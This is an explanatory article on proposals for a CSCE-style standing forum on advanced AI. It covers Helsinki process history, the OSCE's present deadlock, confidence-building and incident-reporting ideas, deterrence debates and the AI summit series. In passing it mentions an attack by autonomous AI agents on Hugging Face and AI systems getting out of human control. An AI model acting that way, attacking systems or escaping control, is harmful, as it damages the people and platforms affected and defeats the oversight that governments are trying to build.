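# Proposals for a Helsinki-style standing forum on advanced AI

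## How the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe worked

A Helsinki-style forum on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed standing process in which rival governments would negotiate over the most capable AI models. The name comes from the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), negotiations among both Cold War alliances and Europe's neutral states that opened in Helsinki in July 1973. Thirty-five states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed its main agreement, the Helsinki Final Act, on 1 August 1975. They kept meeting to review it, and in 1995 the CSCE became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which still exists.

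The participants took part as equals, made decisions by consensus, grouped their agenda into "baskets" of related issues, and met every few years to review their commitments. Most published proposals for a similar forum on AI include only one or two of these features.

### Rules first, then substance

The U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (1986) recounts that Soviet Foreign Minister Molotov proposed an all-European security treaty in 1954, with the United States as only an observer, and that Moscow and its allies presented variants of the idea until 1969. The NATO countries set conditions for attending a conference. The United States and Canada had to be full partners, the agenda had to include human rights and contacts between people, and the two sides had to settle the status of Berlin and open talks on cutting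 forces in Central Europe. The two sides eventually agreed on these terms. The American seat and the human-rights items therefore came from bargaining over Western attendance, though in hindsight they can look like parts of a design.

Ambassadors then spent over half a year on arrangements alone, meeting from November 1972 at Dipoli, near Helsinki. According to a chronology from King's College London, these talks set the framework for everything that followed. On 8 June 1973 the ambassadors agreed on the CSCE's *Final Recommendation of the Helsinki Consultations* (1973), better known as the "Blue Book". Its 96 numbered paragraphs cover the agenda, the right to attend, the chairing of meetings, the working languages and the division of costs. They specify which questions each future committee should take up, and in what terms, but decide almost nothing of substance.

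The conference had three stages. In Stage I, the foreign ministers met in Helsinki from 3 to 7 July 1973, adopted the Blue Book and set out their governments' views, according to the OSCE's *Stage I of the CSCE*. Two days later, the British foreign secretary, Sir Alec Douglas-Home, told the House of Commons that the ministers had approved the book unanimously and that the next stage would be in Geneva (Hansard, 1973).

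The substantive negotiation took place in Geneva during Stage II and lasted 22 months. Specialised committees and sub-committees wrote the drafts, normally in closed meetings, and a Co-ordinating Committee assembled the results. The chair of each committee rotated daily in French alphabetical order, starting from a letter drawn by lot, so no delegation had much chance to use the position to influence the talks.

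Stage III was the signing in Helsinki. The ambassadors at Dipoli left its date and the attendees' rank for the participants to settle during Stage II, so each government could see what Geneva had produced before it decided whom to send.

### Equal seats, outside the alliances

All European states, the United States and Canada had the right to take part, and all but Albania did. Under the CSCE's Blue Book, they took part "as sovereign and independent States and in conditions of full equality". The conference took place outside military alliances, so NATO and the Warsaw Pact had no seats, and members such as Norway and Poland spoke for themselves. An objection from San Marino had the same formal weight as one from the Soviet Union. A state could instead attend as an observer, taking no part in decisions but free to accept some or all of them later.

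Although the participating states had equal standing, they did not share the costs equally. France, West Germany, Italy, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States each paid 8.80 per cent, 44 times what San Marino or Malta paid.

The rule also did not stop allies from agreeing on a position beforehand. A CSCE conference on military confidence-building opened in Stockholm in January 1984. The U.S. Department of State notes that the sixteen NATO members submitted a joint package of proposals a week later, and the Soviet Union and its allies argued for a different approach. Separate seats still let smaller governments raise their own concerns. An American paper on the Final Act in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library describes Romania pressing for recognition of the needs of developing countries, while Malta, Cyprus and Yugoslavia spoke up for non-participating states. Six of those states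 (Algeria, Egypt, Israel, Morocco, Syria and Tunisia) presented their views to the conference in Geneva.

### Consensus as the absence of objection

The CSCE made decisions by consensus, without voting. The ambassadors at Dipoli defined consensus as "the absence of any objection expressed by a Representative" and submitted by him as an obstacle to the decision. A delegate could therefore criticize a text and still let it pass, because only an objection he openly presented as an obstacle would block it. A government that let a text pass could also submit a formal reservation or its own interpretation of the decision, which the conference's Executive Secretary would register and circulate to all participants.

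The consensus requirement covered procedure as well as substance. Participants needed consensus to change the rules, including the consensus rule itself, or to change each state's share of the costs. Every state therefore had a veto at every step, which led to deadlocks.

Delegates could be inventive about procedure when they wanted a result. The Stockholm conference's mandate required it to finish by 19 September 1986, but the text was not ready that evening. The participants agreed to stop the clock in the building, then adopted the document on 22 September and dated it the 19th.

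### The baskets

The agenda had three main subject areas, each with its own committee in Geneva, and these became known as baskets.

Basket I dealt with security. It contained practical military measures and ten principles for relations between states, including the inviolability of frontiers, the peaceful settlement of disputes and non-intervention in internal affairs. Basket II covered trade, industrial co-operation, science and technology, the environment, tourism, transport and migrant labour. Basket III, titled "co-operation in humanitarian and other fields", covered the reunification of families, marriages between citizens of different states, travel, the working conditions of foreign journalists, the flow of printed and broadcast information, culture and education. The Co-ordinating Committee dealt with a further item, on follow-up to the conference.

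The division into three baskets let one committee draft language on family visits while another was still arguing over troop numbers. The results went into a single Final Act, so a government could not sign one basket and leave the others. The U.S. Department of State says the resulting process called for "balanced progress" in all three.

The baskets were also linked in content, because the committees for Baskets II and III had to base their proposals on full respect for the ten principles in Basket I. One of those principles, listed directly after non-intervention, was respect for human rights, so human rights appeared in the security basket too. In the CSCE's *Final Act* (1975), the signatories undertook to apply all ten principles "equally and unreservedly" and to interpret each in the light of the others, so a government accused of repression and the government accusing it could each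 cite a principle in support.

### Political commitments

The Final Act is not a treaty, and it bound its signatories politically but not legally. They stated in the text that it was not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, under which UN members register their treaties. They also promised to publish the whole text at home and make it known as widely as possible. That promise later mattered to the citizens' groups that monitored their own governments.

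The military provisions illustrate how modest the first commitments were. A confidence-building measure is a step, such as giving notice of an activity, that reassures rivals that they are not under threat. The Final Act aimed to reduce the danger of "misunderstanding or miscalculation of military activities" where states lacked clear and timely information. A large exercise near a border, for example, can look like the start of an invasion. The CSCE states agreed to give 21 days' notice of any manoeuvre with more than 25,000 troops, and to state its purpose, the forces taking part, the area and the expected dates.

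The measure had considerable limits, and the signatories recorded that it was voluntary. On Soviet territory it applied only within 250 kilometres of the European frontier. Each host decided how many foreign observers to invite and what they would see. Each state also decided whether to give notice of troop movements, as distinct from exercises. This difference dated from the talks at Dipoli, where the ambassadors had asked for proposals on notifying manoeuvres but only for a study of the question of movements. Two years of bargaining in Geneva did not remove this difference.

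The Stockholm conference, which ran from 17 January 1984 to 19 September 1986, went much further. Its mandate called for measures that were militarily significant, politically binding, verifiable and applicable to all of Europe as far as the Urals. Participants had to give 42 days' notice of land exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 battle tanks, and every November they had to exchange calendars of the coming year's notifiable activities. A state that doubted another's compliance could demand an inspection on the ground or from the air. The other state had to admit the inspectors within 36 hours, but did not have to accept more than three inspections a year.

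The Stockholm measures, too, were only politically binding. Eleven years after making a voluntary promise of notice, the same 35 states accepted foreign inspectors without signing a treaty. It is hard to tell how much of this the CSCE's procedures achieved. According to the U.S. Department of State, the first eighteen months at Stockholm went mostly on a dispute over whether to adopt declarations or concrete measures. The 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev gave the talks a push, but a substantive result came into view only when the Soviet Union signalled in the late summer of 1986 that it would accept on-site inspection. The proposal was already before the forum by then, but it would be a stretch to say that the forum changed the Soviet position.

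### A promise to meet again

For most of its history the CSCE had no permanent secretariat. The host country of each stage appointed one of its own citizens as Executive Secretary, with the agreement of the other participants, and he recruited staff for that stage. The negotiators in Geneva argued over how much of an institution to leave behind, according to the paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, and settled on very little. The signatories of the Final Act promised one meeting, at Belgrade in 1977. That meeting would arrange any others, under the same rules of procedure, and the host would again supply the secretariat.

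At follow-up meetings, participants exchanged views on how each of them had carried out the Final Act, and they considered new commitments. The Madrid meeting, for example, produced the mandate for the Stockholm conference. The dates of the follow-up meetings below come from the OSCE's *Review Conferences*.

| Meeting | Place | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory talks | Dipoli, near Helsinki | November 1972 – 8 June 1973 |
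| Stage I, foreign ministers | Helsinki | 3–7 July 1973 |
| Stage II, negotiation | Geneva | 18 September 1973 – 21 July 1975 |
| Stage III, signing of the Final Act | Helsinki | concluded 1 August 1975 |
| First follow-up meeting | Belgrade | 4 October 1977 – 9 March 1978 |
| Second follow-up meeting | Madrid | 11 November 1980 – 9 September 1983 |
| Conference on confidence-building and disarmament | Stockholm | 17 January 1984 – 19 September 1986 |
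| Third follow-up meeting | Vienna | 4 November 1986 – 19 January 1989 |

The Madrid meeting lasted nearly three years. Between the main meetings, experts also met to discuss narrower subjects. A list from CVCE, a research archive on European integration, includes sessions on the peaceful settlement of disputes at Montreux in 1978 and on the Mediterranean at Valletta in 1979, and a science forum at Hamburg in 1980.

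For the first fifteen years after the Final Act, the conference was therefore "standing" only in the sense that its members had promised to meet again. That changed at a summit in Paris in November 1990. The United States was at first reluctant to hold the summit because it wanted to finish a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, according to an article in Security and Human Rights Monitor (2026). In the summit's final document, the Charter of Paris (published in full by the OSCE), the leaders set up a secretariat in Prague, a Conflict Prevention Centre in Vienna and an office for free elections in Warsaw. Foreign ministers would meet at least once a year, and follow-up meetings would be held every two years and last no more than three months. The secretariat had only a director, three officers and some administrative and technical staff. The change of name to OSCE took effect on 1 January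 1995, according to a publication of the Institute of Europe (2020) in Moscow.

Historians dispute how much the CSCE did to end the Cold War, though the CSCE's *Text of the Charter of Paris for a New Europe* (1990) gave part of the credit to "the power of the ideas of the Helsinki Final Act".

### The OSCE today

The OSCE has 57 participating states, including Russia, Ukraine and the United States, and Russia's war on Ukraine has damaged it badly. After 2021 the states could not agree on a regular budget until March 2026, according to Vindobona's *Agreement Reached Just Before the Summit* (2026), and that budget was about ten per cent smaller and cut more than a hundred posts. In November they agreed on a second budget, of 123 million euros for 2027. The American, Russian, British and French foreign ministers stayed away when the ministerial council met in Lugano, Switzerland, on 3 and 4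 December 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OSCE meets in Switzerland with future clouded by Ukraine war deadlock* (2026). The council ended without a chair for 2027. Russia routinely blocks candidates from NATO countries, Turkey rejects Cyprus and the European Union rejects Georgia, according to EFE's *El consejo ministerial de la OSCE se cierra sin acuerdo* (2026). The Swiss foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, who held the chair for 2026, warned that the organisation would be paralysed without a successor, according to Report's *OSCE chairmanship deadlock threatens organization's future, Cassis says* (2026), and promised to keep looking for consensus until his term ended. Russia blamed the West for the crisis but still sent a deputy foreign minister to Lugano, according to TASS's *OSCE Ministerial meeting to be held in Switzerland's Lugano* (2026).

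## The case for a Helsinki-style forum on AI, and who has made it

No government or scholar appears to have published a proposal that takes the CSCE as the model for AI as a whole. People looking for historical models for AI governance mostly choose others. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars have drawn on the International Civil Aviation Organization, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the physics laboratory CERN and arms control agreements. They discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, especially often. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, even Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, has said he prefers a body like the IAEA within the United Nations. He and the Norwegian prime minister launched a call in September 2026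 for control of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

Several authors have borrowed one or two features of the CSCE, most often its confidence-building measures. A complete design for a Helsinki-style forum on AI therefore has to be pieced together from these partial proposals and the CSCE's own rules.

### A new Helsinki process with AI as one basket

Philip McDonagh, Ireland's ambassador to the OSCE from 2013 to 2017, has come closest to explicitly calling for such a forum. In *The OSCE and a New Style of Diplomacy*, written in May 2025, McDonagh (2026) proposes exploratory talks leading to a summit, which would launch a long negotiation modelled on the CSCE. Governments would review the Helsinki principles and work in up to six baskets. Three would continue the original ones, and the others would cover migration, AI, and the danger that quantum technology could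 break current encryption. The AI basket would deal with AI's effects on public administration, education, work and the military.

McDonagh borrows much of the CSCE's method. He wants negotiators to sift proposals gradually and balance progress across the baskets. He would first hold "talks about talks" to settle the agenda, timetable and decision-making procedure, which he considers an important lesson of the Northern Ireland peace process. He expects the negotiations to produce agreed principles and confidence-building measures.

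This plan is mainly about Europe's relations with Russia, though, and AI is a small part of it. China would have no seat in an all-European process, and McDonagh does not include the loss of control over frontier models in his list of AI questions. He also wants the diplomacy to be slow, with conferences that last for years and include breaks for reflection. A forum on advanced AI could use his method but would need different participants, a mostly different agenda and a faster pace.

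The Nordic Peace Alliance also invokes the Final Act in *Appeal for the Spirit of Helsinki*, published by Lottaz. It warns that Western authorities are handing over decisions to American companies such as Palantir, and calls this a threat to democracy. It asks trade unions, farmers' organisations and researchers mainly for joint study and public education. The appeal shows that "Helsinki" and AI now appear together in political writing, but it is not a design for talks between governments.

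### Confidence-building measures for AI

Proposals for confidence-building measures are more numerous and much more detailed. A 2023 workshop run by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley, produced one list, and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research published another in 2024. Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, sorts such ideas into two groups. The first deals with faults in the software. Developers would publish system cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails, and would mark AI-generated content so that others could check its origin. The second deals with suspicion between states and includes hotlines, agreements to share information about incidents, joint declarations on human control, crisis exercises for officials, and unofficial expert talks, known as Track II.

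Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, doubts that rivals will accept measures that expose their software. A government with an advanced military system has little reason to tell its adversaries where the system fails, since that could reveal gaps in its forces. Other states would also struggle to check what it told them, because it may not be possible to test reliably whether such a system behaves as intended.

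Miotto therefore turns from the software to the weapons that carry it. If a state sends a drone with autonomous navigation to gather intelligence along its border, he argues, its neighbours may care less about how well the software works than about why the drone is there. The OSCE already has procedures for such questions in the Vienna Document, which developed from the 1986 Stockholm measures, and he adapts several of them.

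| Vienna Document measure | What participants already undertake | Miotto's version for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Defence planning | Exchange plans, budgets and doctrines for the coming years | Add spending on AI research, weapons that use AI, and doctrines for using them |
| Doctrine seminar | Senior officers, diplomats and academics discuss changes in doctrine | Discuss how AI is changing doctrine and the structure of forces |
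| Hazardous incidents | Explain a military incident to other states through a point of contact | Explain, for example, why a drone with faulty navigation crossed a border |
| Communications network | Exchange military information | Record the place, type of weapon and nature of each AI incident |
| New weapons | Demonstrate a new type of major weapon to all other participants | Show what AI adds to, say, an armoured vehicle, without sharing the software |

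All of this would be voluntary. Miotto thinks the war in Ukraine makes an update of the Vienna Document itself unlikely any time soon, so he asks OSCE states to draw on it anyway and states elsewhere to copy it. He can point to a precedent. Between 2013 and 2016 the OSCE states adopted sixteen voluntary measures on cyber security, including exchanges of information on doctrine and the reporting of vulnerabilities. Russia annexed Crimea in the middle of that period, so a very bad relationship did not stop the OSCE from agreeing on small things. (Whether states then did what they had agreed is a separate question.)

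These measures are harder to transfer to frontier AI. Miotto considers only narrow systems, built for tasks such as image recognition, in weapons such as tanks and combat aircraft. He leaves out warships and nuclear command, and treats AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence as strictly hypothetical. A frontier model is software and may not be part of any weapon. The closest equivalent to a weapon's hardware is the data centre, and visitors to a data centre learn little about the model running there. Miotto's shift from software to hardware therefore helps least with the systems that a forum on advanced AI would mainly discuss. Incident reports and points of contact transfer much better, because a government can report what a system did without revealing how it works.

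Chinese and European experts have discussed similar measures in Track II meetings. According to *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, the participants wanted to introduce them gradually, in phases. Experts do not commit their governments, so their views are weak evidence of what Beijing would accept, but they do suggest that Chinese specialists are comfortable with an approach that Europeans associate with the CSCE.

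Nadibaidze (2022), in *Commitment to Control Weaponised Artificial Intelligence*, borrows a different device, the political declaration. She proposes that states commit to human control over the use of force, with the OSCE as the platform because of its inclusive membership. The idea was plausible when the paper appeared in January 2022, about five weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The OSCE's Parliamentary Assembly and its Forum for Security Co-operation had both formally discussed military AI between 2019 and 2021, according to Miotto, but neither has done so recently.

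### Ideas from OSCE figures, and a rival design

People who hold or have held OSCE posts have also spoken about AI, but they have not proposed a new CSCE for it. Federica Onori, an Italian member of parliament, is the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's special representative on AI. Decode39's *OSCE pushes for balanced AI governance* reports that she wants rules that reconcile regulation, democratic safeguards and economic competitiveness, and it presents the OSCE as a platform for co-ordination among parliaments. Legislators could use such a platform to compare their laws, but it would not bring rival governments into a negotiation.

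Thomas Greminger, a former OSCE secretary general, now directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP). In August 2026 he endorsed a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. The compact comes from *The Essential Convergence*, a report by the Strategic Foresight Group. States would agree on what counts as an extreme risk, on minimum safeguards and on ways to respond together. Greminger describes this as a light framework instead of heavy regulation.

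The compact Greminger describes differs from the CSCE because it has a single subject, extreme risk, and so no baskets for governments to trade across. He never mentions the CSCE, though his career could easily lead readers to take the compact for a Helsinki plan. His precedents are co-operation on the ozone layer, infectious disease, climate change and nuclear proliferation, along with recent UN agreements on cybercrime and the oceans. He does share the CSCE's starting point that rivals with different world views can co-operate if they see the same threat.

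Bayer (2025), in *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance*, starts from the same point but proposes a body quite unlike the CSCE. Her Global AI Treaty Organisation would include all the major powers, however hostile to one another, and the large AI companies. Its only aim at first would be to prevent a global catastrophe, which she compares to an alien invasion that makes governments set aside their feuds. Its standards would include a system for signalling and overseeing work on artificial general intelligence, basic safety requirements, and a way to respond when an AI system misbehaves. States could add further subjects later through optional protocols.

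Bayer's scheme conflicts with the Helsinki model in two ways. The CSCE put human rights on the agenda, but Bayer would keep any reference to them out of the agreement because she thinks organisations that do not discuss values co-operate more successfully. Her example is the engineering standards body IEEE. She also wants a means of enforcement, which the CSCE lacked. Advanced AI applications would reach other software through registered interfaces, and the organisation could suspend the access keys of anyone who broke the rules. Her scheme is therefore a rival to a Helsinki-style forum, and it is useful because it shows how someone with the same worry might reject the baskets. In a longer academic version, *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* (2025), Bayer also wants the European Union to lead.

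### Common security

Arguments for talking to a rival about AI often rely on an older idea called common security, the view that a state in an arms race can be safe only by cooperating with its rival. *Common Security*, a 1982 report by an international commission under the Swedish politician Olof Palme, made the term widely known. The commission's members included Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, and Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser on relations with the United States.

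The commission reasoned that neither side could win a nuclear war. When one side built new weapons for protection, the other felt threatened and built more, which left both in greater danger. The commission concluded that security had to rest on a shared interest in survival instead of the threat of mutual destruction. It wanted negotiated arms cuts and a zone in Central Europe without battlefield nuclear weapons. Its report came seven years after the Final Act, so the Helsinki diplomats were not applying its theory, but the theory offers a reason for the kind of process they set up.

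The same reasoning can apply to AI if haste makes accidents more likely. A government that fears falling behind may let its developers skip tests. Its rival sees this and does the same. If one of their systems then gets out of control, it may harm both countries, including the one that was ahead.

### The argument for a forum

The case for a forum rests on four premises, which different authors defend separately:

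1. Some dangers from AI cross borders, whoever builds the system.
2. Rival powers will not accept rules made without them.
3. Rivals can agree on conduct without agreeing on values.
4. Repeated meetings make small promises worth keeping.

The easiest of these premises to defend is that some dangers cross borders. Greminger recalls in his GCSP article that the governments at the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, agreed that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature". In their call, the Finnish and Norwegian leaders cite the recent attack by autonomous AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers around the world share models. But the premise covers only some of people's worries about AI. Bayer points out that risks to jobs and freedoms call for policies that will differ from country to country. A shared danger is therefore a good reason for a safety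 basket, but baskets on benefits and rights need a further argument.

The CSCE's history supports the claim about rules made without rivals, since Western governments would not attend until the United States had a full seat. The call of September 2026 may have the same problem. Twenty-two leaders endorsed it, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Their reasons cannot be inferred from the list, and they could still sign.

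Foreign companies, however, often follow European Union rules they did not write, because they want to sell in the European market. A large market can therefore impose some rules on outsiders. It seems much less likely that it could impose them on another state's military or intelligence services, or on a model a company never offers for sale in Europe.

Even if this premise holds, it shows only that the main rivals must take part. In *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) consider co-operation between the United States and China crucial to effective global governance, but those two could meet alone. To justify including thirty or more other states, supporters of the forum must also argue that these states will suffer from accidents, will host powerful systems, or can suggest compromises that neither rival could be seen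 to propose.

Very different authors support the claim about conduct and values. Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, used the AI model Astra to help draft *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal*, a plan for a permanent dialogue between Washington and Beijing. He argues that the two governments can reduce risks that threaten both without sharing a political system or a philosophy of regulation. The Final Act's provision for notice of manoeuvres worked on that basis, since Soviet and American generals could disagree about communism and still both want warning of a large exercise.

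For Bayer, an agreement on conduct works because nobody raises values. CSCE participants, however, argued about values for years. The Helsinki version of the claim is more demanding, since it requires governments to agree on conduct while they continue to argue about values at the same conference.

The point about repeated meetings comes from the theory of repeated games, which studies how people or states behave when they expect to deal with each other again. Suppose that a state gains an amount *g* by breaking a promise once, and that co-operation is worth *b* to it in every later round. Let *p* be the chance, after each round, that another round will follow. If one breach ends the co-operation for good, the state does better to keep its promise as long as

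*g* < *b* × *p* / (1 − *p*).

The future is worth nine times *b* when *p* is 0.9, so only a large temptation would justify a breach, but it is worth only *b* when *p* is 0.5. A fixed date for the next meeting raises *p*, and small promises keep *g* low. This plausibly explains how the CSCE moved from voluntary notice to inspections.

The formula also implies that a forum would do less to restrain a government that expects AI to give one side a decisive victory. Such a government may think there will be few later rounds. Its *p* falls and its *g* rises, and scheduled meetings do little to change either.

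### The deterrence objection

People who put deterrence first believe that rivals keep the peace because they fear the consequences of breaking it. They consider a forum of minor importance at best. At worst, they think it does harm, because a scrupulous state will slow down and disclose its work while an unscrupulous one joins, benefits from the goodwill and carries on as before.

Critics of the idea can point to Russia. In November 2026 its chief negotiator, Vladimir Medinsky, called for a European settlement "imbued with the spirit of Helsinki". Averre (2026) replies in *Russia keeps violating a major Cold War deal* that Moscow has spent the past decade violating some of the Final Act's most fundamental commitments. The Final Act did not prevent these violations, so supporters of an AI forum cannot easily claim that a similar text on AI would do better.

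The objection is stronger if a lead in AI could be decisive, as many leaders seem to believe. According to *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024), a briefing from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, leaders of great powers frequently equate progress in AI with an arms race and worry about the status of those who lag behind. President Trump said in July 2026, "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period." In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang set out a deterrence strategy for AI, based on a standoff in which each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because its rivals would sabotage the project.

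McDonagh argues that Europe never had to choose between deterrence and the CSCE. He distinguishes the two, but thinks a balance between different approaches to security is what works. The history supports him. NATO and the Warsaw Pact kept their armies and nuclear weapons throughout the negotiations, and the Final Act did not require anyone to disarm. Notice of military manoeuvres also guarded against miscalculation, which can cause deterrence to fail. Rivals in the standoff that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe would need to guard against it too. If they are ready to sabotage each other's AI projects, each needs to know what the other is building and what would provoke an attack.

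Deterrence also works poorly against accidents, because the threat of retaliation cannot deter a cyberattack that no government ordered. The threat might still persuade governments to supervise their developers more closely. But after an attack, the victim has to find out whether it was deliberate, and a channel for asking before anyone retaliates would be useful.

This is a good reply to someone who regards a forum as a replacement for deterrence, but it is less persuasive to someone who thinks a lead in AI would be both decisive and safe to hold. In the nuclear standoff, each side could already destroy the other, so a few hundred extra warheads brought little advantage. If AI let one side escape that mutual vulnerability, that side would no longer share the interest that common security requires. The dispute therefore depends on how decisive a lead would be and whether the leader could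 control the system that gave it the lead. Nobody knows either answer. A government that is unsure can reasonably continue to compete and still agree to report accidents.

### A reconstructed forum

The following design combines the CSCE's procedures with commitments that various authors have suggested for AI. The combination and its numbers are illustrative.

The participants would include the United States, China, and other states that develop frontier models or make essential equipment for them, such as Britain, France, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Some neutral states, perhaps Switzerland and Singapore, would help broker compromises. African, Latin American and South Asian states would also need seats, since these systems will affect their citizens even if those states build none. A forum of about forty governments would be close in size to the CSCE. Other states could attend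 as observers and accept parts of the outcome later, as the CSCE allowed.

The CSCE's rules offer no ready answer to how Taiwan and AI companies would take part. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but China would not let it participate as a sovereign state. Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation avoids this problem by calling its members economies, and Taiwan belongs to it as "Chinese Taipei", but a security forum might not be able to do the same. Companies control most frontier models, and Bayer would make them members. In a Helsinki-style forum, only governments would have seats, and each would answer for the companies on its territory, though company engineers could advise the committees.

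A preparatory round would come first, as it did at Dipoli. For about six months, ambassadors would negotiate the agenda, rules of procedure, working languages and cost shares. They would also have to agree on definitions of "frontier model" and "serious incident". As in the Blue Book, they would list the questions for each committee and leave the answers to the main negotiation.

The security basket could begin with a promise to report serious incidents. If an AI system broke into computers in another country, the government responsible for its developer would inform that country through a permanent point of contact within, say, three days, and would answer its questions. This combines Miotto's adaptation of the Vienna Document with the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' request for systems to share incident reports. Governments could also give 21 days' notice before a developer on their territory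 began an exceptionally large training run, the computation that produces a new model. The notice would give the run's purpose, expected dates and planned safety tests. This would be the closest parallel to the notice of manoeuvres, though an imperfect one, because outsiders can see an army assemble far more easily than they can see a model in training.

The benefits basket could include a goal from the same leaders' call, which is to give countries in every region access to scientific expertise and trusted means of evaluating AI. States with experienced testing institutes could promise to train evaluators from states without them, share tests that do not reveal dangerous information, and set aside computing time for foreign researchers. Governments of countries without a frontier developer would then have something to gain from the forum besides information about accidents elsewhere.

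The rights basket would be the hardest to write. It could draw on the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024 after about two years of negotiation. GPPi, a policy institute in Berlin, points out that non-European states can join it. China is unlikely to accept that convention as it stands, so the basket might start with narrower promises, as the CSCE did with family visits and journalists' working conditions. Governments could promise to make it easier for AI researchers to travel and meet, and not to punish employees who report a serious danger to the authorities. As in 1975, every government would have to publish the whole text at home.

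The three committees would work separately, but their results would go into one political document, which the participants would adopt by consensus. The first review meeting would follow a year later, about half the time between the Helsinki Final Act and the Belgrade meeting. Each government would submit a written account of what it had done, and any other government could ask for clarification, as states already can under the Vienna Document. Between review meetings, experts would meet every three months, the same interval that Bishop suggests for his bilateral dialogue. They would compare incident reports and propose changes to technical definitions, such as the size of a training run that requires notice. The next review meeting would decide on these changes by consensus.

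## The case for summits and voluntary declarations

A Helsinki-style forum would spend its first months on rules of procedure, while governments can hold an AI summit without first agreeing on such rules, a charter, or how to divide the costs. The host chooses a date and a theme, invites the guests it wants, and circulates a declaration that each guest may sign or ignore.

That makes summits fast. On 17 June 2026 the heads of several AI companies had lunch at Évian with the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies. Less than five months later, on 9 November, French president Emmanuel Macron gathered about fifty participants in Paris and by video. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the meeting followed up on the lunch and ended with a signed declaration on the most advanced models. The CSCE's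 ambassadors at Dipoli took longer than the time between these two meetings to agree on an agenda.

Leaders come to these meetings, and so do the people who run the companies. The prime ministers of Britain, Canada and Japan took part in Macron's meeting alongside Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to AWP's *KI-Risiken*. The companies can make promises that a government could not easily make for them, such as building in a way to stop a model during training. Altman has asked for more of this contact. At Évian he told the G7 leaders that countries needed an "international forum" to set testing standards and provide impartial analysis of risks, according to KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). (Supporters of a standing forum could quote him too, since he seems to want something more permanent than a lunch.)

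Although Csernatoni (2024) complains of "summit pageantry" in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, she thinks summits are well placed to deal with fast-moving, high-risk technologies and to bring the right people together. She also considers voluntary commitments crucial in the early stages of regulation. But she worries that the most influential governments and companies at these summits could take over and write the rules for everyone else.

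Summits also allow willing governments to adopt a declaration when others refuse to sign it. Under the CSCE's consensus rule, one formal objection would have stopped the text. The drawback of summits is that the states whose behaviour matters most may be the ones that refuse.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The summit series has so far had four main meetings, and the next is due in Geneva in 2027, with Switzerland as host.

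| Summit | States behind the main text | United States | China | Main theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28, and the European Union | Signed | Signed | Safety |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27, and the European Union (ministers' statement) | Signed | Did not sign | Safety, innovation and inclusion |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58, and several international bodies | Did not sign | Signed | Investment, access and adoption |
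| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 | Signed | Signed | Access and development |

The British government called the first summit about a year after the launch of ChatGPT. Michelle Donelan, its technology secretary, admitted there that people disagreed on how, when or even whether the risks would materialise, according to The Logic. The United States and China nevertheless signed the same declaration, which warned of possible "catastrophic" harm. This is probably the best evidence for summits, because two rivals endorsed a shared description of the danger without a preparatory conference on the scale of Dipoli.

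In Seoul, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish their safety protocols. One of them was Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement. Summits can therefore sometimes get a promise from a company even if its government does not sign a statement. Csernatoni points out that neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul summit produced a binding agreement to pause high-risk development.

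The theme changed sharply in Paris. France, with India as co-host, renamed the event the AI Action Summit. Observer's *In Paris, Tech CEOs and Global Leaders Shift Stances on A.I. Safety* (2025) quotes Altman as saying that Bletchley had been "more focused on safety", while many of his own conversations in Paris were about investment in infrastructure. The Prime Minister's Office's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the Canadian release of the summit's text, lists priorities beginning with access to AI and including jobs, energy use and market concentration. The list mentions safety as one of several adjectives. The participants did launch some practical projects, including a platform for public-interest AI and an observatory on AI's energy use.

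The Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration* lists 58 states as signatories, along with international bodies and other organisations, but not the United States or the United Kingdom. The two governments gave different reasons. Vice President JD Vance said that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry and that American AI would not become a tool for authoritarian censorship, according to DW. A British spokesperson quoted by Tech Monitor said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security. *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (Jackson, 2025) reports that a British minister denied his government was siding with Washington. Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cyber security.

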